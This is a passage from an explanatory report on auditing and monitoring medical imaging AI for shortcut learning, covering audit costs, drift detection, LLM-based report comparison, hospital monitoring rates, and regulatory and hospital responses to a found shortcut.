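*Black Sheep in the Herd* reports that an automatic search for irrelevant cues did as well as human supervision or better, and it describes the human search as extremely labour-intensive. But it gives no hours in that comparison, and the images show everyday objects.

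*MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a shortcut audit of medical test questions rather than a deployed model. A language model looked for images with visible text that could give away the answer, and a separate check looked for implants, tubes and other traces of treatment. People then reviewed samples of the results. They judged 142 of 150 rewritten sets of answer options and 45 of 46 edits to image hints medically valid, and they confirmed all 50 sampled cues. These results are encouraging about what the software flagged or changed, but they provide little evidence about the shortcuts it missed. The researchers also say that the samples don't replace validation of the whole set.

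*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports the actual cost of one step, verifying suspected shortcuts. The researchers spent $310.40 generating 3,880 images to verify 194 suspected shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures, or $1.60 per shortcut. That is about half the cost of one expert minute in the example, but it leaves out the time people had already spent choosing the 194.

*MEDebiaser* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the clinical workflow. The system trains a model on images that may show several conditions at once, which can teach it to confuse conditions that often occur together. Physicians then mark the relevant areas only on images where the model seems biased, instead of on the whole dataset. The researchers report less physical and mental work for physicians and engineers. That could mean fewer hours, but perceived effort can't be used to budget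 an audit. The aim was also to repair a model rather than to list its shortcuts.

Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by taking a dataset with complete expert labels and training models on it with several planted cues. One team would get the full labels, and another would get software and 400 reviews. Both would record their hours and list the shortcuts they found. Researchers could then count the planted cues each team missed, although natural cues might be harder to find than planted ones.

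### What full labelling adds

The break-even calculation doesn't account for the difference in what the two approaches produce. A human-in-the-loop audit produces a list of shortcuts with evidence for each. With full labelling, an auditor gets a table of cases and can calculate from it how common each diagnosis is and how often the model is wrong.

If experts label every case, the auditor doesn't need to correct for how software chose the sample, and the figures for the dataset are exact apart from labelling errors. The statistical methods in the previous section can give unbiased estimates from far fewer labels, but those estimates are least precise for rare subgroups, where shortcuts tend to do the most harm.

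In the invented X-ray example, 4% of patients have a collapsed lung and no drain, so a random sample of 400 would include about 16 of them. If the model were right about four, its true accuracy in that group could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Labelling 10,000 X-rays would provide about 400 such patients and narrow the range to about 21–30%, at a cost of $16,667. Lu, Sattler and colleagues ran into this problem at Stanford. Doctors considered 13 Hispanic men with cancer, whose race was recorded as "Other", to be at risk of dying within a year, and one of the team's models flagged none of them. The team could draw no conclusion about many subgroups that had fewer than ten patients.

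Full labelling also covers the cases that software does not flag. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used software to check the reference labels of 1,047 test questions whose answer is a medical risk score. They audited labels, not shortcuts. A language model recalculated each score five times without access to the original label. At least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the information given.

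Physicians then recalculated 50 scores, mostly without seeing either label. They agreed with the software on 37 and with the original label on 10. The 50 came from the questions where the two labels differed most, which used physicians' time efficiently but means that neither figure applies to the whole set. Nobody checked a random sample of the questions where the labels agreed, though both could be wrong. The five runs also failed to reach a clear majority on 160 questions. Physicians reviewing all 1,047 would have covered both groups. The study doesn't report how many hours the 50 took, so it can't be used to estimate how long the rest would take.

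Labels can also be reused across audits. Suppose a hospital wants to compare three products on the same 5,000 cases. It would pay $8,333 once for full labelling, whereas three separate audits at $4,533 each would cost $13,600. Even if the second and third audits needed only ten hours of engineering each, the total would be $8,800. Verdicts on candidate shortcuts are harder to reuse, because another model may group the images differently or rely on other cues.

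Diagnosis labels alone won't reveal a shortcut. Experts can also label suspected cues, though this takes more time per case. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, notes that human labelling can still miss patterns that people can't perceive. A hospital with 1,000 cases would therefore do well to label all of them and still spend some engineering time searching them for cues.

### Costs that budgets leave out

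False alarms use up expert time without exposing a fault. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), a study of software that looks for errors in radiology reports, correctly counts every report sent to a person, whether or not the error is real. In the example, a review costs $3.33. If half of the flagged cases are genuine, finding each genuine one costs $6.67. If only 5% are, it costs $67. Clinical software can have the same problem. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told Hardner (2026), in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, that detection tools can slow radiology down because someone has to work out which detections are false.

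A missed shortcut could cost far more than the audit. For 10,000 cases, the audit in the example saves $12,133 compared with full labelling. Suppose that missing a serious shortcut would cost the hospital $200,000 in repeat scans, extra treatment and compensation. The expected loss would exceed the saving if the audit's chance of missing one were more than six percentage points higher than full labelling's. Nobody has measured that difference. The audit could even be less likely to miss a shortcut, since software can flag cues that no expert would think to label.

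Getting access to data takes time with either approach. At Stanford, an employee with special permissions had to extract one model's predictions, and several IT teams had to coordinate to produce lists of each doctor's patients. The 115 hours of work were spread over 8–10 months. When Lu, Sattler and colleagues asked ten decision makers what hindered routine audits, eight named poor demographic data and five named lack of access to data. An outside auditor may also have to negotiate with the manufacturer for the model's internal activations, which many of the grouping methods need.

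Repeat audits should be cheaper than the first. At Stanford, 40 of the 115 hours were spent mainly on rewriting code and drafting presentations, and the researchers estimate that they could repeat the audit in about 75 hours. At the engineer's rate in the example, that would cost $6,000, so four such audits a year would cost a hospital about $24,000.

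## Repeating the audit while the model is in use

An audit's findings can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because hospitals replace scanners, revise protocols and use the model on new kinds of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds that changes in disease prevalence, coding systems and data from other software can alter how an unmodified model behaves. Vendors also release new versions, which may rely on different cues.

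Performance doesn't always decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that the figure is not an estimate for pathology products. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 for 19 weeks after deployment, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. But a steady average can hide a growing problem in a small subgroup.

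### How an unchanged model gets worse

In the invented example of 1,000 X-rays at the start of the audit, 160 of the 200 patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain. Suppose the hospital starts using the model in the emergency department, where doctors have treated fewer patients. Of the next 200 patients with a collapsed lung, only 80 have a drain. The model's accuracy within each subgroup stays the same.

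| Subgroup | Accuracy | Cases before | Errors before | Cases after | Errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung, drain | 95% | 160 | 8 | 80 | 4 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 25% | 40 | 30 | 120 | 90 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 80% | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 93% | 750 | 52 | 750 | 52 |
| All cases | | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 156 |

The error rate rises from 10% to 15.6%, and the number of missed collapses rises from 38 to 94. If d is the share of collapsed lungs with a drain,

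sensitivity = 0.95 × d + 0.25 × (1 − d)

Each ten-point fall in d therefore lowers sensitivity by seven points. Here d falls from 80% to 40%, so sensitivity falls from 81% to 53%.

A hospital that has already measured the two accuracies can use the formula to set a minimum for d in advance. If it wants the model to detect at least 75% of collapsed lungs, d must stay above about 71%. Staff can estimate d from radiology reports without repeating the whole audit. The formula assumes that the accuracies haven't changed, so the hospital needs to measure them again if it gets a new scanner or a new version of the model. The experts' judgment that a drain is a shortcut for this task would still hold.

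### Watching inputs and outputs

Software can detect some changes before anyone has a correct diagnosis. In the example, the share of X-rays that the model flags as showing a collapsed lung falls from 22.4% to 16.8%. A control chart raises an alert when a figure moves further from its usual value than chance would normally explain. The threshold is often three standard deviations. With 1,000 X-rays a week, the lower limit would be about 18.4%, so the fall would trigger an alert in a typical week. With 100 a week, the limit would be about 10%, and the chart would probably miss the change.

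*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring systems that use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which suits small, lasting changes better. To detect a fall, the software updates a running total each week:

new total = max(0, old total + expected share − observed share − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. Suppose the hospital with 100 X-rays a week uses an allowance of 2.8 percentage points and an alert threshold of 21. A lasting fall from 22.4% to 16.8% would add an average of 2.8 points a week to the running total, so the software would typically raise an alert after about eight weeks.

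An alert doesn't identify the cause of a change. The model would also flag fewer X-rays if fewer patients had collapsed lungs. A drain detector would help by showing that the share of X-rays with a drain had fallen from 21% to 13%. A radiographer could then explain that the X-rays now come from the emergency department. CheXstray, another system that *FAMOS* describes, combines information from image files, the model's scores and a network's representation of the images into one measure of change. A combined measure may detect changes that no single chart would show, but someone still has to work out what caused them.

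*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that it developed itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Software raises an alert when images arrive from an unfamiliar scanner model or when a measurement falls outside the range seen before. Staff look for trends every week and review each algorithm every year. Radiologists can accept the results of four algorithms, reject them or send them for correction. Specialists correct the output of four others.

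The weekly counts revealed two faults. One algorithm stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the scans' description, and another stopped receiving them after a change to the clinic's computer systems. The clinic fixed the first fault and retired the second algorithm because it already had an alternative. Both faults were failures to deliver images to the algorithms, not shortcuts, and most of the 17 algorithms outline organs or process images rather than diagnose disease. The example shows that routine monitoring is feasible, but it doesn't show that monitoring finds shortcuts.

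The Mayo Clinic also has the data it used to develop its algorithms, so it can compare new patients with the original ones. Buyers of commercial products often can't, because manufacturers seldom describe the original patients in enough detail. They can use the cases from their first audit as the baseline instead.

Monitoring for shortcuts also requires software that records the relevant cues. AutoQC, the software in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, could do some of this work. Radiologists and data scientists chose which potentially misleading cues it should check, including lettering and the direction of the view. The study used 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC removed all the lettering from 88.5% of the test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. It identified only 34% of poor-quality images, mainly because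 it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. When the researchers excluded images with those faults, it identified all the remaining poor-quality images.

The study also shows why a monitor shouldn't rely only on the information stored with an image. The series description, a standard text field, gave the view direction for only 56.5% of X-rays. In 2.9% of those, software using it would have classified a side view as a frontal one. AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image on a system with 100 processors, so a weekly check of 1,000 X-rays would take nearly five hours. The researchers tested it only on stored collections, so its value as a live monitor is unproven.

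### Comparing predictions with reports

A hospital can measure errors directly by comparing the model's predictions with later radiology reports, test results or diagnoses. Language models can now extract the findings from reports. Radiology Partners, an American practice, uses them this way before and after deployment, according to *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* in Radiology Business.

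*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025) tested the approach on a detector of bleeding inside the skull made by Aidoc, a medical AI company. The study covered 332,809 head CT scans from 37 practices, and the detector had flagged 13,569 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since surpassed, read the reports with an accuracy of 0.995, according to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*. Its one error came from a report that described the bleeding outside the summary section. One error at that accuracy implies that only about 200 reports were checked, too few to show how often rarer mistakes occur. The detector's false alarms were related to several clinical and technical factors, which would be good candidates to test as shortcuts.

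Even a small error rate in reading reports can badly distort the results when a disease is rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines this with simulations. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans show bleeding and a detector finds 180 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. A language model recognises all 200 reports of bleeding but misreads 0.5% of the other 9,800, which adds 49 false cases. If the detector correctly marked all 49 as negative, it would appear to have missed 69 of 249 bleeds, and its measured sensitivity would fall to 72%.

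Experts therefore need to review disagreements before anyone counts them as the model's errors. In *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a study that Aidoc summarises on its website, a language model compared reports on 11,999 scans with the output of a commercial detector of blood clots in the lungs, and radiologists reviewed the discrepancies. The researchers looked for a discrepancy rate that stayed above its expected range, so that a single week with a high rate would not count as a lasting change.

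Reviewing disagreements between a model and clinicians can take a lot of work. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, a fracture detector and radiologists disagreed on 182 cases (15.6%). At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 cases a month would have 156 disagreements to review. The detector was wrong on 109 of the study's 1,174 cases, so if one side was right in each disagreement, the radiologists were wrong in at least 73 of the 182. A hospital that treated every disagreement as a model error would count many of the radiologists' mistakes as the model's.

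To look for shortcuts, the auditor can then compare the model's confirmed errors by suspected cue, scanner, ward and view.

### Why experts must also review agreements

A shortcut can lead to the same error in the detector's output and in the label extracted from the report. For example, a report may mention a collapsed lung to explain why the patient has a drain, even though the lung has since re-expanded. If a language model records this as a current collapse, its label will match the output of a detector that responded to the drain, and comparing the two will not reveal that both are wrong.

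The opposite error can occur when radiologists see the model's output before writing their reports. After the change in the invented example, the model misses 94 collapsed lungs. Suppose radiologists, reassured by the model's output, also miss 30 of them. Disagreement review can find the other 64, but the 30 remain among 768 X-rays for which the model's output and the report are both negative. A random sample of 76 of these X-rays has a 95% chance of including at least one missed collapse. A sample of 100 would contain about four on average.

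A monitoring system that doesn't use reports has a similar blind spot. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks to do the same task as an FDA-cleared detector of bleeding inside the skull. The system needs only the detector's outputs and flags a case when too few of the networks agree with the detector. The researchers tested the system on 2,919 scans.

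| Agreement with the detector | Detector right | Detector wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and all five networks agreed with it on 138 of them, or 23%. Reviewing only disagreements would have missed these 138 errors. Most involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it, so they are not necessarily evidence of a shortcut. But networks trained on similar data could also share a shortcut.

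The system's usefulness also depends on how common bleeding is. At a prevalence of 5%, close to that among the hospital's outpatients, it raised false alarms on 1.4% of cases for negative results, and the relative gain in accuracy was only 0.41%. It was much more useful for positive results, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14% and a relative gain of 38%, provided that radiologists corrected the errors it flagged.

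Random review matters even more when no radiologist reads the images. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals then have no reports to compare with the model's output, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays it calls normal.

Hospitals should sample positive and negative agreements separately, because negative ones usually far outnumber positive ones. The reviewer shouldn't see the model's output or the original report. For a small collapsed lung, a later CT scan may provide a better answer than a second look at the same X-ray. Staff could spread the work over a year in monthly batches, like the cancer registry's, and use an e-process so they can stop early.

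### How often hospitals monitor their models

In 2024, 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Most of those hospitals did not continuously check for changes in data or performance. The review also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

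Monitoring in radiology appears to be similarly patchy. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare AI results with radiologists' diagnoses. They also interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Most of the AI projects the radiologists discussed were not yet in full clinical use. Where monitoring took place, it most often meant comparing AI results with reports by hand. The radiologists said they lacked time and resources and were unsure how to monitor so many different products. All 16 had experience of AI or an interest in it, so other departments may do less.

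Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that none of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments described a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. The article does not name the review behind this finding, so it is hard to check how the reviewers chose the studies or defined oversight. The headline's claim that oversight ends at deployment goes further than the finding, because a study may not describe oversight that exists.

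In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials of outcomes such as death or serious illness. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup. Hospitals can therefore rarely rely on published trials in place of their own checks. The review doesn't show how many hospitals monitor their devices, because the researchers did not systematically record how much physicians supervised them.

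None of these figures covers checks for shortcuts specifically. A hospital could count as monitoring its AI while tracking only overall accuracy or whether the software is running.

### What the rules require

American rules for devices already on the market rely heavily on reports of harm. Under the FDA's medical device reporting regulation, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. A shortcut may never lead to such a report, because if a model misses a small collapsed lung, the doctor may not know about the error or connect it with the software. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

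The FDA increasingly emphasizes monitoring throughout a product's life. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. Abulibdeh and colleagues call these plans a starting point and want hospitals to track performance over time as well.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after release. Article 72 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. To carry out Article 72, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes tracking late diagnoses, errors by subgroup and how often physicians override the system, and recommends using purchase contracts to divide the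 work between the provider and the hospital. The text of Article 72 does not include these suggestions.

Neither Article 72 nor the FDA's reporting regulation mentions shortcuts. A manufacturer's monitoring plan could therefore omit any comparison of patients with and without a drain. Hospitals can ask for such comparisons in the purchase contract, along with notice of every new version.

### Acting on a finding

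Someone has to be responsible for acting when monitoring uncovers a shortcut. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that hospitals, vendors and regulators do not always have clearly assigned responsibilities for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association has tried to assign them in a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties. Some of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed emphasised their own duty to patients, while others thought vendors shared the responsibility. Some also wanted vendors to compensate hospitals for collecting performance data.

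The table applies the main responses to the invented collapsed-lung model.

| Response | Who can do it | What it would mean here | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict use | Hospital, vendor or regulator | Stop using the model on patients who have not been treated | Staff may overlook the restriction |
| Warn users | Hospital, vendor or regulator | Tell doctors that a negative result is unreliable without a drain | Doctors may still trust the output |
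| Repair | Vendor, or a hospital that built the model | Retrain it so that drains have less influence | The new version may use another shortcut |
| Withdraw | Hospital locally, vendor or regulator more widely | Stop using the model altogether | Patients lose any benefit it provided |

Restricting use is the best first step here, because the hospital can do it immediately and the harm falls mostly on untreated patients. A warning alone may not be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study followed biased predictions, although nobody had warned them about a specific fault. If the software can't reliably tell treated patients from untreated ones, the hospital should suspend the model until the vendor repairs it.

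*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. The hospital in the example might investigate when the share of collapsed lungs with a drain falls below 75%, and suspend the model at 71%, when its sensitivity would fall to the 75% minimum. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends naming an accountable owner for each system, who could make that decision without waiting for a committee. The hospital should also tell the vendor, since other customers may have the same problem. It may also have to report serious incidents to the regulator.

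The hospital should investigate the cause of the errors before retraining the model. If they come from a wrongly configured scanner, changing the model could hide the fault without fixing it. Before putting a repaired model into use, the hospital can test it on the stored pairs of X-rays with and without an added drain, then on recent patients. It should also search for new candidate shortcuts. *High Time for Pathology AI* also advises keeping a rollback plan. If an update fails, the hospital can return to the previous version, but it would have to keep the restriction in place because that version still has the shortcut that led to the repair.

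Regulators and manufacturers can act more widely through recalls. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis that linked 6% of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to recalls, with nearly half of the recalls occurring within a year of clearance. That figure covers faults of every kind, so it doesn't show how many recalls, if any, involved a shortcut.
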